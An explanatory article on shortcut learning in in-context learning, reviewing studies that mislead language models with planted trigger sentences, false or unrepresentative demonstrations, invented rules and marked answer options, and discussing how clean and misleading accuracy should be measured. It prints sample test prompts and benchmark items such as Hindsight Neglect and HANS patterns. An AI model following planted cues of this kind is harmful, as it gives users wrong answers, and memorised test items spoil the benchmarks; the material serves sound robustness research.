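# What accuracy on clean and misleading inputs shows about shortcuts in in-context learning

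## Rules and shortcuts in in-context learning

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and it can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples are only text that comes before the question, and they do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the practice in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and tested it at scale on GPT-3, typically with 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. The older alternative is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the weights on thousands of examples of one task.

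A short prompt for judging film reviews might run like this:

> Review: A warm and funny movie. Label: positive
>
> Review: This film drags for two hours. Label: negative
>
> Review: A cheap, charmless film. Label: negative
>
> Review: The movie deserves every prize it won. Label: positive
>
> Review: A clever movie with a perfect ending. Label:

Each of the first four lines is a demonstration, an input with its answer. The last line is the query, the new input the model must answer. The rule is the relation between input and answer that the prompt's writer intended. Here, the answer is presumably meant to indicate whether the reviewer liked the film.

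In the demonstrations, both positive reviews also contain the word "movie" and both negative ones contain "film", so a model could label all four correctly by checking the noun and ignoring the opinion. That would be a shortcut, a decision based on a surface feature that matches the rule's answers in the demonstrations but not in general. The feature, here the choice between "movie" and "film", is called the cue. Other cues include the length of a text and the position of the right answer in a list.

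The tester decides that sentiment is the rule and the noun is the shortcut, since the prompt doesn't specify this. The decision is usually based on what people would take the task to be.

### Three kinds of test item

To find out which of the two a model uses, a tester can vary the query and keep the demonstrations fixed.

| Kind of item | Query | Rule's answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
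| Aligned | A clever movie with a perfect ending. | positive | positive |
| Cue-free | The cast is a delight to watch. | positive | none |
| Conflict | A lazy movie with nothing to say. | negative | positive |

On an aligned item, the rule and the shortcut give the same answer, so a correct answer is no evidence of which one the model used. Adding more aligned items does not help, because a model that reads only the noun and a model that reads only the opinion would give the same answer on every one.

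Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained small networks on artificial documents that state one value for an item several times, later state a new value once, and then ask for the current value. "Take the latest value" and "take the rarest value" give the same answer in every such document, so no test on these documents can show which rule a network follows. All 75 trained networks reached an accuracy of at least 0.999. Liao and Liang then edited the documents so that the latest value was no longer the rarest, while the correct answer stayed the same, and the networks responded differently. In one configuration, with three networks that differed only in their random seed, the edit shifted the odds towards the rarest value in 10% of documents for one network, 48% for another and 98% for the third.

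In a conflict item, as in the edit, the rule and the shortcut give different answers. If the model answers wrongly, it may have followed the cue or it may be bad at the task. Cue-free items help to tell these apart because they show how well the model does without the cue.

Work on image classifiers uses a similar division. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid textures over photographs of ten kinds of object and fitted simple classifiers to features from existing vision networks. When the texture matched the object in every training image, the classifiers scored 1.000 on new images with matching textures, 0.114 when texture and object disagreed, and 0.356 with the texture removed. When the texture matched only at the rate expected by chance, they scored 0.579, 0.569 and 0.659 on the same three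 tests. On an ordinary test, with images like those in training, the first group would rank far ahead. That group could still recognise some objects without the texture (chance is 0.1), which the conflict score alone would not show, because a contradictory texture reduced accuracy almost to chance.

### From trained networks to prompts

The idea of shortcuts is older than in-context learning. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system can get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but it will then wrongly accept that "The actor was paid by the judge" also implies "The actor paid the judge". McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect this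 failure, because in MNLI, a standard training set for the task, they counted 2,158 examples that supported the word-overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradicted it.

Their test, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. It covers word overlap and two narrower versions of it. The heuristic gives the right answer in half of the pairs, which are the aligned items, and the wrong answer in the other half, the conflict items. McCoy and colleagues tested four systems trained on MNLI, all of which did well on MNLI's own test set. The systems were almost always right on the aligned items but mostly scored under 10% on the conflict items, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, then the state of the art, got 0% on simple reversals, where it had to recognize that "The judge called the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer called the judge". Scores this far below chance are hard to explain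 as confusion, which would produce scores closer to 50%. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe, so much of the problem came from the training set.

Those figures are for systems from 2019. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes a related dependence, on associations between sentence patterns and subject areas, in large language models that have been through many rounds of training.

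A year after HANS, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped such cases as shortcuts, which they defined as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One example is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. Another is a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In its training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes were moved.

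Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that at least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test pictures from the same source cannot show which rule a network uses. Pictures with varied sizes would reveal a network that counted white pixels but not one that relied on location. Conflict items in a prompt have the same limit, because they can only rule out reliance on the cue that the tester thought to vary.

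*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) found that models take up shortcuts from a prompt. To the researchers' knowledge, it was the first study of shortcuts that involved no training. In-context learning had at first seemed less prone to the problem than fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues warned that fine-tuning a large model on narrow data can lead it to exploit spurious features, and they listed a lower risk of learning an overly narrow distribution among the advantages of prompting. But a handful of demonstrations can also contain a perfect coincidence, as the film prompt does.

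*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys the work that followed. It distinguishes "acquired" shortcuts, which a model picks up from a match between cue and answer in the demonstrations, from "instinctive" ones, which it brings from training, such as a preference for the first option. An instinctive shortcut can distort the same accuracy figures without any such match, so a tester has to measure it separately before attributing errors to the demonstrations.

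### Four ways to mislead a model

Researchers have set up the disagreement between right and wrong answers in four main ways.

- A planted cue: the tester inserts an irrelevant feature into the demonstrations of one label, then into queries that deserve another. If every positive review in the prompt ends with the word "water", the query might be "A dull, endless film. Water". Tang and colleagues used words, symbols, neutral sentences and even Shakespearean style in this role.
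- Correct but unrepresentative demonstrations: every label is true, but two features always occur together. In an example from Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, positive film reviews have the label 1 and negative restaurant reviews the label 0. The query is a positive restaurant review, which should get 1 if the label stands for sentiment and 0 if it stands for topic.
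- Wrong or conflicting labels: some or all of the demonstrations carry a false answer, as when "A warm and funny movie" has the label "negative". Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tried systematic swaps, random labels and prompts with half the labels correct. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, spoiled a single demonstration. If "4 ? 2 = 6" and "5 ? 3 = 8" show that the question mark means addition, one stray "3 ? 4 = 12" suggests multiplication.
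- A consistent false rule: all the demonstrations agree with one another and with a principle that is untrue. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, present a home-made law of "motion force", mass times final velocity divided by time, with three worked examples. The query gives a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds and asks for its actual average net force. Physics gives 8 newtons, because only the change in velocity counts, and the false law gives 24.

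With a planted cue or unrepresentative demonstrations, everything in the demonstrations is true, and the tester needs a specially chosen query to reveal the shortcut. Wrong labels and false rules pull the model towards a wrong answer even on an ordinary query.

Wrong labels can be hard to distinguish from a false rule. When Halawi and colleagues swap every label by the same scheme, the prompt follows a consistent but unusual rule. Li and colleagues say their material differs from noisy or ambiguous labels because a model can work out the demonstrated rule, and the difficulty is in judging whether it applies to the query. Their prompt introduces the law as the writer's own theory and then asks about a real object, so they can justifiably score 24 as a mistake. A prompt with swapped sentiment labels usually contains no such hint. A user might want the labels swapped, in which case the answer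 a tester marks wrong is what the user wanted.

### What "clean" means

Papers in this area compare a misleading condition with a "clean" one, but they define "clean" differently. Tang and colleagues call a test set clean when it lacks the planted trigger, so their clean queries are cue-free. Jiao and colleagues call the demonstrations clean when all of them are correct. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026), a test of AI agents that read charts on web pages, the clean version of a task has a normal chart instead of a misleading one. Other studies report accuracy on aligned items, which preserve the match between cue and answer.

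Clean accuracy can vary greatly depending on which condition is called clean. A model that could only follow the noun in the film prompt would score 100% on aligned items and about 50%, by guessing, on a balanced set of cue-free ones. A paper could report either figure as clean accuracy. The term is safe only as a general name for accuracy in the undisturbed condition, and only if the writer states each time whether that means aligned items, cue-free items or correct demonstrations. Its counterpart, misleading accuracy, is how often the model gives the intended answer when the demonstrations or the query favour a wrong one.

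### Prior knowledge

Most language models can tell praise from complaint before they see any demonstrations. A model's prior knowledge is what it can already do on a task without them. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, measured it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. The model scored 90.4% with no demonstrations and 92.5% with eight correct ones. An accuracy above 90% on such a task is therefore very weak evidence that the model learned a rule from its prompt.

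Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it saw in training. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) called the first task learning and the second task recognition. In task recognition, the model sees film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", identifies the task as sentiment classification, and applies what it already knows. It doesn't matter which label is paired with which review. Labelling "The movie is great" as negative does no harm, because the demonstration still shows that the task is about sentiment. In task learning, the model learns from how the reviews and labels are paired.

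Robustness is easy to misread because a model can appear robust by ignoring the pairing of inputs and labels. Such a model keeps its accuracy when a tester swaps or scrambles the labels, and it does not pick up a planted cue, since a cue works only through its pairing with a label. Its accuracy therefore looks steady on a plot of clean against misleading accuracy. A model that attends closely to its demonstrations will lose accuracy on the same test, although it is the better learner. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that random labels lowered accuracy by only 0 to 5 percentage points for most of the models they tried. They interpreted this as a sign that the models made little use of the pairing, not that the models had recognized the labels as false.

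Testers can rule out prior knowledge by choosing a task that nobody could do without the demonstrations. Jiao and colleagues require that a model perform at chance level when the prompt has no demonstrations. Besides the unknown operator, they use invented vocabulary, in which "blimontar glemorax" means "red hat". Pan and colleagues keep the familiar reviews but replace the label words with numbers, letters or symbols. They found that even these labels are not quite neutral, because "0" is associated with "negative", so they randomly reassign the labels to classes for every prompt.

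In Li and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, the correct answer to the motion-force question has to come from prior knowledge, because every demonstration contradicts it. A model that used prior knowledge of physics and disregarded all demonstrations would do very well on this benchmark but be useless for in-context learning. Li and colleagues therefore report the benchmark results beside those on ICLEval, where the demonstrated rules are valid and the model is supposed to follow them.

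## Planting a cue in the examples

Tang and colleagues tested planted cues on six models from two families, GPT-2 from OpenAI and OPT from Meta. The largest, OPT-13B, has 13 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026, so the scores are now mainly history. The procedure has aged better. It has four steps:

1. Choose a trigger, the piece of text that will act as the cue, and a target label, such as "positive".
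2. Add the trigger to demonstrations that have the target label, and to no others.
3. Collect test items that deserve a different label, and add the trigger to them as well.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on these items with its accuracy when neither the prompt nor the test items contain the trigger.

With four demonstrations, the result might look like this:

> Review: A tender and clever film. This is a shortcut. Label: positive
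>
> Review: The plot goes nowhere. Label: negative
>
> Review: I laughed from start to finish. This is a shortcut. Label: positive
>
> Review: Two hours I will never get back. Label: negative
>
> Review: A dull script and wooden acting. This is a shortcut. Label:

The query is a conflict item: the review is negative, but the sentence at the end points to "positive".

The main experiments used four demonstrations, with the trigger at the end of each text. In-context learning is sensitive to the choice of demonstrations, so Tang and colleagues scored candidate prompts on separate validation data and averaged the results of the ten best. This kept a few bad prompts from skewing the average. When they compared good, medium and bad prompts, the good ones gave no protection against the trigger.

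On SST-2, a collection of film reviews, OPT-13B scored 96.03% with the original prompts. Its accuracy fell by 20.63 percentage points to 75.40% when the trigger was a single word, and by 33.72 points to 62.31% when it was the sentence "This is a shortcut." It therefore still answered most conflict items correctly. On MR, another set of film reviews, the single-word trigger reduced GPT2-large's accuracy from 63.46% to 22.01%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models within a family tended to lose more accuracy.

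The paper gives this word as "water" in the description of the set-up but as "movie" in the results, so it is unclear which was used. "Movie" would be a poor choice, since real film reviews of both kinds contain it.

### What the controls rule out

A drop on the triggered items has at least two duller explanations. The extra text might damage the demonstrations, so that the model no longer picks up the task, or it might change how the query reads. Tang and colleagues checked for both by putting the trigger in one place at a time. For OPT-13B on SST-2, the four combinations gave these accuracies:

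| | Clean test items | Test items with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 96.03% | less than 4 points' difference |
| Demonstrations with the trigger | 94.47% (word), 92.47% (sentence) | 75.40% (word), 62.31% (sentence) |

When only the demonstrations contained the trigger sentence, accuracy changed little, so the demonstrations still worked. The change was within 5 points for every model and dataset except GPT2-large on SST-2, which gained 6.44 points. When only the test items contained the trigger, accuracy again did not fall much, so "This is a shortcut." does not by itself make a model classify a negative review as positive. Accuracy fell sharply only when both the demonstrations and the test items contained the trigger.

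It would have been useful to also test a prompt with the trigger in demonstrations of both labels. The trigger would then not predict the label, but the query would still share a sentence with the demonstrations. If accuracy still fell, the cause would be the repeated sentence rather than its pairing with a label. The pairing is the more likely cause, since there is no obvious reason for an uninformative sentence to push answers towards the target label, but the two controls do not rule out repetition.

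### Position, style and frequency

Tang and colleagues also varied the trigger's position. The drop in accuracy was largest when the trigger was at the end of the text and smallest when it was placed randomly.

A later test found the opposite pattern. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted the letters "cf" in film reviews for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 gave the planted label 85% of the time when the letters were at the start of the text, 71% when they were in the middle and 67% when they were at the end. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 48%, 41% and 34%. However, GPT-4's rates varied a lot from run to run, and this prompt also contained false labels. All 16 demonstrations were negative reviews, but eight of them had both "cf" and the label "positive". The disagreement with Tang and colleagues could therefore come from the prompt as easily as from the models.

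The kind of trigger mattered less in Tang and colleagues' tests, where letters, symbols, common words and rare words had broadly similar effects. Repeating a word up to eight times increased the drop in accuracy. Writing style also worked as a trigger. When the demonstrations with the target label imitated the Bible or Shakespeare, accuracy fell noticeably on test items in the same style. Style is the most realistic of these triggers, because texts from one source often share a style without anyone planting it. It was a weaker cue than odd letters in Wang and colleagues' test, where GPT-4 gave the planted label on 35% of items in Bible style and 89% of items with "cf".

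The oddest result is that, in Tang and colleagues' prompts with eight demonstrations, accuracy dropped more when only one demonstration carried the trigger than when four did. They read this as a remarkable ability to spot potential shortcuts. A simpler reading is that the model copies the label of the one demonstration that ends like the query, which requires no pattern across examples. But copying should be at least as easy with four triggered demonstrations, so this doesn't explain why one lowered accuracy more.

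Adding demonstrations generally weakened the effect. Three of the four OPT models lost most with only two demonstrations, and OPT-13B lost most with four.

### When a model prefers one label

The procedure has a flaw in its third step. If the target label is "positive", the misleading set contains only negative reviews, while the original test set contains both kinds. Suppose a model ignores the trigger but favours "positive", and gets 98% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones right. It would score 89% on a balanced test set and 80% on the misleading set, and the 9-point difference would look like reliance on the trigger. A model that answers "positive" to everything also ignores the trigger, but its accuracy would fall from 50% to zero.

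Both GPT-2 models did behave this way on OLID, a collection of social media posts, where they labelled every post as offensive. Tang and colleagues left those results out and avoided tasks on which predictions were heavily biased towards one label. But they kept GPT2-base in the test on CR, a set of product reviews, where it scored 52.38% and then lost 42.52 points with the sentence trigger. The model may have followed the sentence, or the triggered prompts may have made it give the target label to almost everything. The control with clean test items does not show which happened, because a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50% there too.

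A label preference cannot fully explain OPT-13B's loss of accuracy. With the sentence in its demonstrations, the model scored 92.47% on clean SST-2 items. If half of those items belong to each class and every error fell on the class used for the misleading set, accuracy on that class would be about 85%. It was 62.31% when the queries also contained the sentence, so at least 22 points of the loss depend on the trigger in the query. The same calculation for the word gives at least 13 points.

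A better comparison would use the same items with and without the trigger. It would also add the trigger to items whose correct label is the target. On those items, a model that follows the cue should do well, while a model confused by the extra text should do badly. Repeating the test with the other label as the target would show whether the model has a fixed preference for one label.

Tang and colleagues also tested a task with no fixed set of labels for the model to prefer. The model had to copy a director's name from a sentence about a film. A trigger such as "##" surrounded the director's name in the demonstrations but an actor's name in the queries. GPT2-large's accuracy fell from 76.88% by as much as 44.4 points. OPT-13B's fell from 81.65% by less than 8 points, in contrast to its large losses on sentiment. Tang and colleagues suggest that the trigger was weaker in this task because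 its position varied.

A preference for one answer can also make a model look robust. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. After training with one of the four methods, Gemma-2-2B answered D on 54% of the questions that had no hint. Such a model will rarely follow a hint towards A, B or C, whether or not it has learned to ignore hints.

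Gupta and colleagues therefore added a stricter count, which treats every wrong answer as following the hint and leaves out questions whose correct answer is the letter the model tends to choose. By this count, the method removed only 18% of the hint-following for hints placed just after the answer options, half as much as a competing method. Testers could use the same kind of count for cues planted in demonstrations.

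### Cues from the choice of examples

The choice of examples alone can create a cue in a prompt, without any inserted text. Wang and colleagues built prompts of this kind from HANS, the 2019 test of heuristics in natural language inference. Of the 16 demonstrations in each prompt, eight shared a sentence pattern and a label, and the other eight came from SNLI, an ordinary inference dataset, and had the opposite label.

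In one of the six patterns, a clause is the object of a verb such as "knew" or "believed". "The professors knew that the students ran" implies that the students ran, but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not imply that the tourists shouted. If every demonstration with such a clause has the label "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second, the pattern becomes a shortcut to that label.

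This design handles label preference much better. The test set for each pattern had 1,000 items of each class, all with the pattern, so half were aligned items and half were conflict items. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy without demonstrations and reported the gap between the two classes. For clauses under a verb, the results were as follows:

| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-3.5: gap between classes | GPT-4: accuracy | GPT-4: gap between classes |
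|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 81 points | 58% | 84 points |
| Pattern always with "entailment" | 56% | 86 points | 67% | 66 points |
| Pattern always with "non-entailment" | 78% | 30 points | 51% | 98 points |

With "non-entailment" demonstrations, GPT-4 gave the same answer to nearly every item, and Wang and colleagues describe it as misled. But it already favored one answer without any demonstrations. Its accuracy was 58%, with a gap of 84 points between the two classes, which means it got about 100% of one class right and 16% of the other.

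The gap has no sign, so it doesn't show which class a model was biased towards at the start. GPT-4 improved when the pattern came with "entailment", and GPT-3.5 improved when it came with "non-entailment". Perhaps the two models began with opposite biases, and the demonstrations slightly strengthened GPT-4's and partly corrected GPT-3.5's.

With some other patterns, the biased demonstrations helped. When all the examples with prepositional phrases were labeled "non-entailment", GPT-4's accuracy on sentences with that pattern rose from 96% to 100%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 89% to 85%. Overall, Wang and colleagues judged GPT-3.5 easier to mislead on this task. Both models were March 2023 versions.

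The choice of examples can also introduce length as a cue. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) selected real, correctly labelled examples, taking the longest from one class and the shortest from the other. In their SST-2 prompts with 16 demonstrations, one class averaged 60 words and the other 10, including the fixed wording around each review. They tested five open models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights and plotted each class's accuracy in six groups of test items, sorted by length.

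These plots distinguish use of the length cue from a preference for one label. A model that only favors one label should do better on that class at every length, while a model that uses the cue should do better on short items from the class whose demonstrations were short, and on long items from the other class. Schoch and Ji found that accuracy did depend on length in this way. The bias generally appeared from about eight demonstrations and typically grew as they added more, up to 32. On HANS, a difference of about three tokens (words or punctuation marks) between the classes' average lengths was enough to produce the bias.

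Tang and colleagues' planted sentence, by contrast, had less effect as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. The findings are compatible if a model can match a distinctive sentence from one example but needs several to pick up a difference in average length. Neither study tests that explanation.

Schoch and Ji also tried to undo a length bias through prompting. They fine-tuned models on 200 length-biased examples, then gave them 16 demonstrations in the prompt. Randomly chosen demonstrations counteracted the bias, but demonstrations with the opposite bias made the models adopt that bias instead. A test prompt with random demonstrations could therefore hide a length shortcut that fine-tuning has left in the weights.

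These prompts all contain much stronger cues than ordinary prompts do. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, took demonstrations from standard datasets with known spurious patterns, such as MNLI, and tested models on HANS and other datasets that lack those patterns. LLaMA and Alpaca, two related families of open models with 7 to 65 billion weights, were only mildly sensitive to the patterns, and far less so than fine-tuned models. Using demonstrations without the patterns instead made little difference.

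That is reassuring about everyday prompts, but it is weak evidence that the models would avoid relying on a cue if the examples contained one. A handful of MNLI examples may not include a given pattern, whereas fine-tuning covers thousands of examples. Tang and colleagues planted the cue in the prompt's examples.

### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of Tang and colleagues' exact test on models released in 2025 or 2026. The most similar test uses multiple-choice questions and marks one option with a small black square. In the version that *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes, the square is next to the correct option in every demonstration but next to a wrong option in the final question.

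Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave a similar test to ten models, three of which were reasoning models, trained to work through problems at length before answering. The questions came from MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions. Chua and Evans took those on which the square was not next to the model's original answer, and counted how often the model switched to the marked option. To see how often answers change for no good reason, they also put the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" before the questions. Five of the models gave these results:

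| Model | Switched with a black square | Switched with a white square | Switched with a neutral phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 12.9% | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 15.8% | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 21.6% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 12.1% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 22.0% | 1.3% |

The squares clearly affected all five models, and reasoning models were not consistently more resistant than the others. Each question is its own baseline, so a fixed preference for one letter would not count as a switch. The white square was a precaution in case the models had seen the black one in their training data. It affected these models less, with the rate falling by half for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a single symbol can give a poor estimate of how prone a model is to shortcuts.

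These percentages are not comparable with the drops in Tang and colleagues' study, which used two labels and scored accuracy. Following the square is also less clearly a mistake than calling a film review positive because it ends with "This is a shortcut.", a sentence that does not read as an instruction. A square that has marked the right answer in every example looks like an answer key, and Chua and Evans quote Gemini's written reasoning that the user wanted the marked option.

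Researchers were still using the squares in 2026. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) includes them among six kinds of misleading cue, and Gupta and colleagues used them as one of five kinds that they left out of training. Their two models date from 2024, however, so their results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond to a planted cue.

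## Correct examples that mislead

A prompt can mislead a model without any planted text or false labels. This can happen when two features predict the labels equally well, because the demonstrations don't show which one decides the answer. Researchers call such demonstrations underspecified. Si and colleagues tested more than 20 pairs of features this way, including sentiment and topic in film and restaurant reviews.

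They write each feature as a function that gives a text the value 0 or 1. The first, h1, is the property that the dataset's own labels record, such as sentiment. The second, h2, is an alternative, such as topic or length. In every demonstration, h1(x) = h2(x), and the label is this shared value. In every test item, h1(x) ≠ h2(x), so the whole test consists of conflict items. If f(x) is the model's answer, its accuracy on a feature h is:

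> accuracy on h = (number of test items with f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test items)

With only two possible answers, the accuracies on h1 and h2 sum to 100%, so a score near 50% means the model shows no clear preference.

Each prompt had 16 demonstrations in random order, eight with the label "0" and eight with "1". The 1,200 test items were also balanced, so a model that always answered "1" would score 50% on both features and would not seem to prefer either. Si and colleagues averaged the results over three random samples of demonstrations.

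### What two GPT-3 models preferred

The tests covered two versions of GPT-3. OpenAI had trained davinci only to continue text, and had trained text-davinci-002 further to follow instructions. On film and restaurant reviews, both generally relied much more on sentiment than on the alternatives, which included length, capital letters, the word "food" and whether the review ended in an exclamation mark or a full stop. On a collection of online comments, neither clearly relied more on toxicity than on alternatives such as the religion a comment mentions.

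The models differed on two tasks with pairs of texts, MNLI's inference task and BoolQ's yes/no questions about a passage. Text-davinci-002 more often labeled inputs by the property the dataset was about, while Davinci tended to label them by the alternative. Davinci's use of superficial features varied widely on MNLI. Its accuracy was 87.9% on genre (government documents or fiction) and 69.5% on word overlap, but only 52.3% on sentence length and 41.9% on negation words.

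Davinci may also have followed genre because it was bad at inference. Conflict items can't distinguish a model that can use either feature but favours one from a model that can use only one. A prompt in which implication predicts the label and genre doesn't would help tell them apart, as cue-free items do for planted cues.

None of these preferences is a mistake in itself, because the labels are bare digits and whoever wrote the film and restaurant prompt could have wanted to sort by sentiment or by topic. If the tester chooses sentiment as the rule, accuracy on h1 is the misleading accuracy and accuracy on h2 is the shortcut rate. If the tester chooses topic, the two scores swap, even though the answers are the same.

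More demonstrations of the same kind should not settle the matter either. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, describe in-context learning as inference about which task, out of those represented in training, produced the prompt. On this view, each demonstration shifts the odds between two tasks:

> odds after the prompt = odds before it × (probability of example 1 under task A / its probability under task B) × (the same ratio for example 2) × …

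If both tasks make every example equally probable, each ratio is 1, and the examples don't change the odds set by training. The theorems of Tong and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrations differ statistically between any two tasks, and how quickly examples identify the right task depends on the other task whose demonstrations are statistically closest to its own.

### Steering the preference

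Si and colleagues next chose an intended feature and tried four ways of pointing the model to it:

- Label words: the labels name the feature, for example "short" and "long" instead of "0" and "1".
- Instruction: a sentence at the top of the prompt describes the feature and asks the model to use it.
- Explanations: a stock sentence after each demonstration gives the reason for its label, such as the exclamation mark at the end.
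- Disambiguating examples: in half of the demonstrations the two features disagree, and the label follows the intended one.

The first row below gives the average accuracy on the intended feature without help, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| | Davinci, towards h1 | text-davinci-002, towards h1 | Davinci, towards h2 | text-davinci-002, towards h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
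| No help | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

(The h1 columns leave out the sentiment datasets, where the models already followed h1 almost perfectly, so a model's two starting figures don't sum to 100%.)

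Instructions had almost no effect on Davinci, as expected for a model not trained to follow them. In the last row, eight of the 16 demonstrations contradicted h1, yet text-davinci-002 followed h2 on only 51.6% of test items on average. If labels are never wrong, a single example on which the features disagree should be enough to rule one of them out. Evidently the model either did not rule out features this way or could not use some of the features it was supposed to switch to.

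The averages also hide large differences between features. On MNLI, label words raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on the government/fiction distinction from 28.7% to 95.5%, but lowered its accuracy on sentence length from 27.3% to 22.8%. Disambiguating examples raised accuracy on length to only 40.1%. Si and colleagues found it generally hard to steer towards features unrelated to meaning. Text-davinci-002 still sorted reviews by sentiment when an instruction pointed to a feature like punctuation and, in a separate test, when disambiguating examples did. In these cases, sorting by sentiment is an error and not just a preference, because the user has indicated a different feature in the prompt.

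### Judging a bet by its outcome

Some underspecified prompts have a clear right answer because the question states the rule. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Two of the winning tasks use correct but misleading demonstrations.

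One of them, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet. The answer should depend on the expected value, the average result weighted by probability. The prompt contains ten solved examples, in all of which good bets win and bad bets lose. In the query, the outcome goes the other way. Two of the demonstrations and a query look like this:

| | The bet | Expected value | What happened | Right decision? |
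|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of winning $5 | −$818.55 | lost $900 | no |
| Demonstration | 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $250 | +$173.50 | won $250 | yes |
| Query | 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of winning $5 | −$46.70 | won $5 | no |

In the query, the bet's expected value is 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = −46.70 dollars, so taking it was a bad decision that happened to pay off. A model that judges the decision by its outcome will label it right. Human contractors agreed with the intended answers on every item in a sample, so the task is not ambiguous to people, unlike the film and restaurant prompt.

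These items test whether a model relies on the outcome, but a correct answer does not show that the model calculated an expected value. In all three bets above, it could also answer correctly by checking whether a win or a loss is more likely. Telling these two methods apart would require bets with a small chance of a very large win.

### Repetitive Algebra

The second task uses simple equations such as "73 = a + 34". The first nine demonstrations all have the answer 39, and the tenth has the answer 35. The query's answer is also 39, and the model has to choose between 39 and 35.

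Solving the equation and copying the most frequent answer both give 39, while copying the most recent answer gives 35. The query is therefore a conflict item for the recency shortcut but an aligned item for the frequency shortcut, so a high score doesn't show that the model can do algebra. In the example that McKenzie and colleagues print, the query is −11 = c + −50, which differs from the ninth demonstration only in the letter, so a model could copy the answer from there.

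On this task, accuracy fell with model size in the GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic families that McKenzie and colleagues tested, and mostly rose, or fell and then rose, in others. The pattern was clearer on Hindsight Neglect, where small models scored about 50%, which is chance, and models trained with roughly 10^22 arithmetic operations or more scored below chance. Among OpenAI's models, accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4.

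Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's tasks on PaLM, a Google family whose largest member took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. They found a U-shaped curve, in which accuracy falls and then recovers, on six of the 11 tasks. PaLM's results on the two tasks with misleading demonstrations were as follows:

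| | 1 billion weights | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Hindsight Neglect, after one complete solved prompt | 53.0% | 21.3% | 62.5% | 84.1% |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task", which in Hindsight Neglect is understanding how the bet turned out. In their account, the smallest models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and the largest can ignore it and do the real one. They call this speculative and did not test it, but it fits the scores. The 8-billion-parameter model gave the outcome-based answer 80% of the time, which guessing can't explain. The account also implies that the 1-billion and 62-billion models got nearly the same score for different reasons. The smaller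 model would be guessing, while the larger would be getting some bets right and judging others by their outcome.

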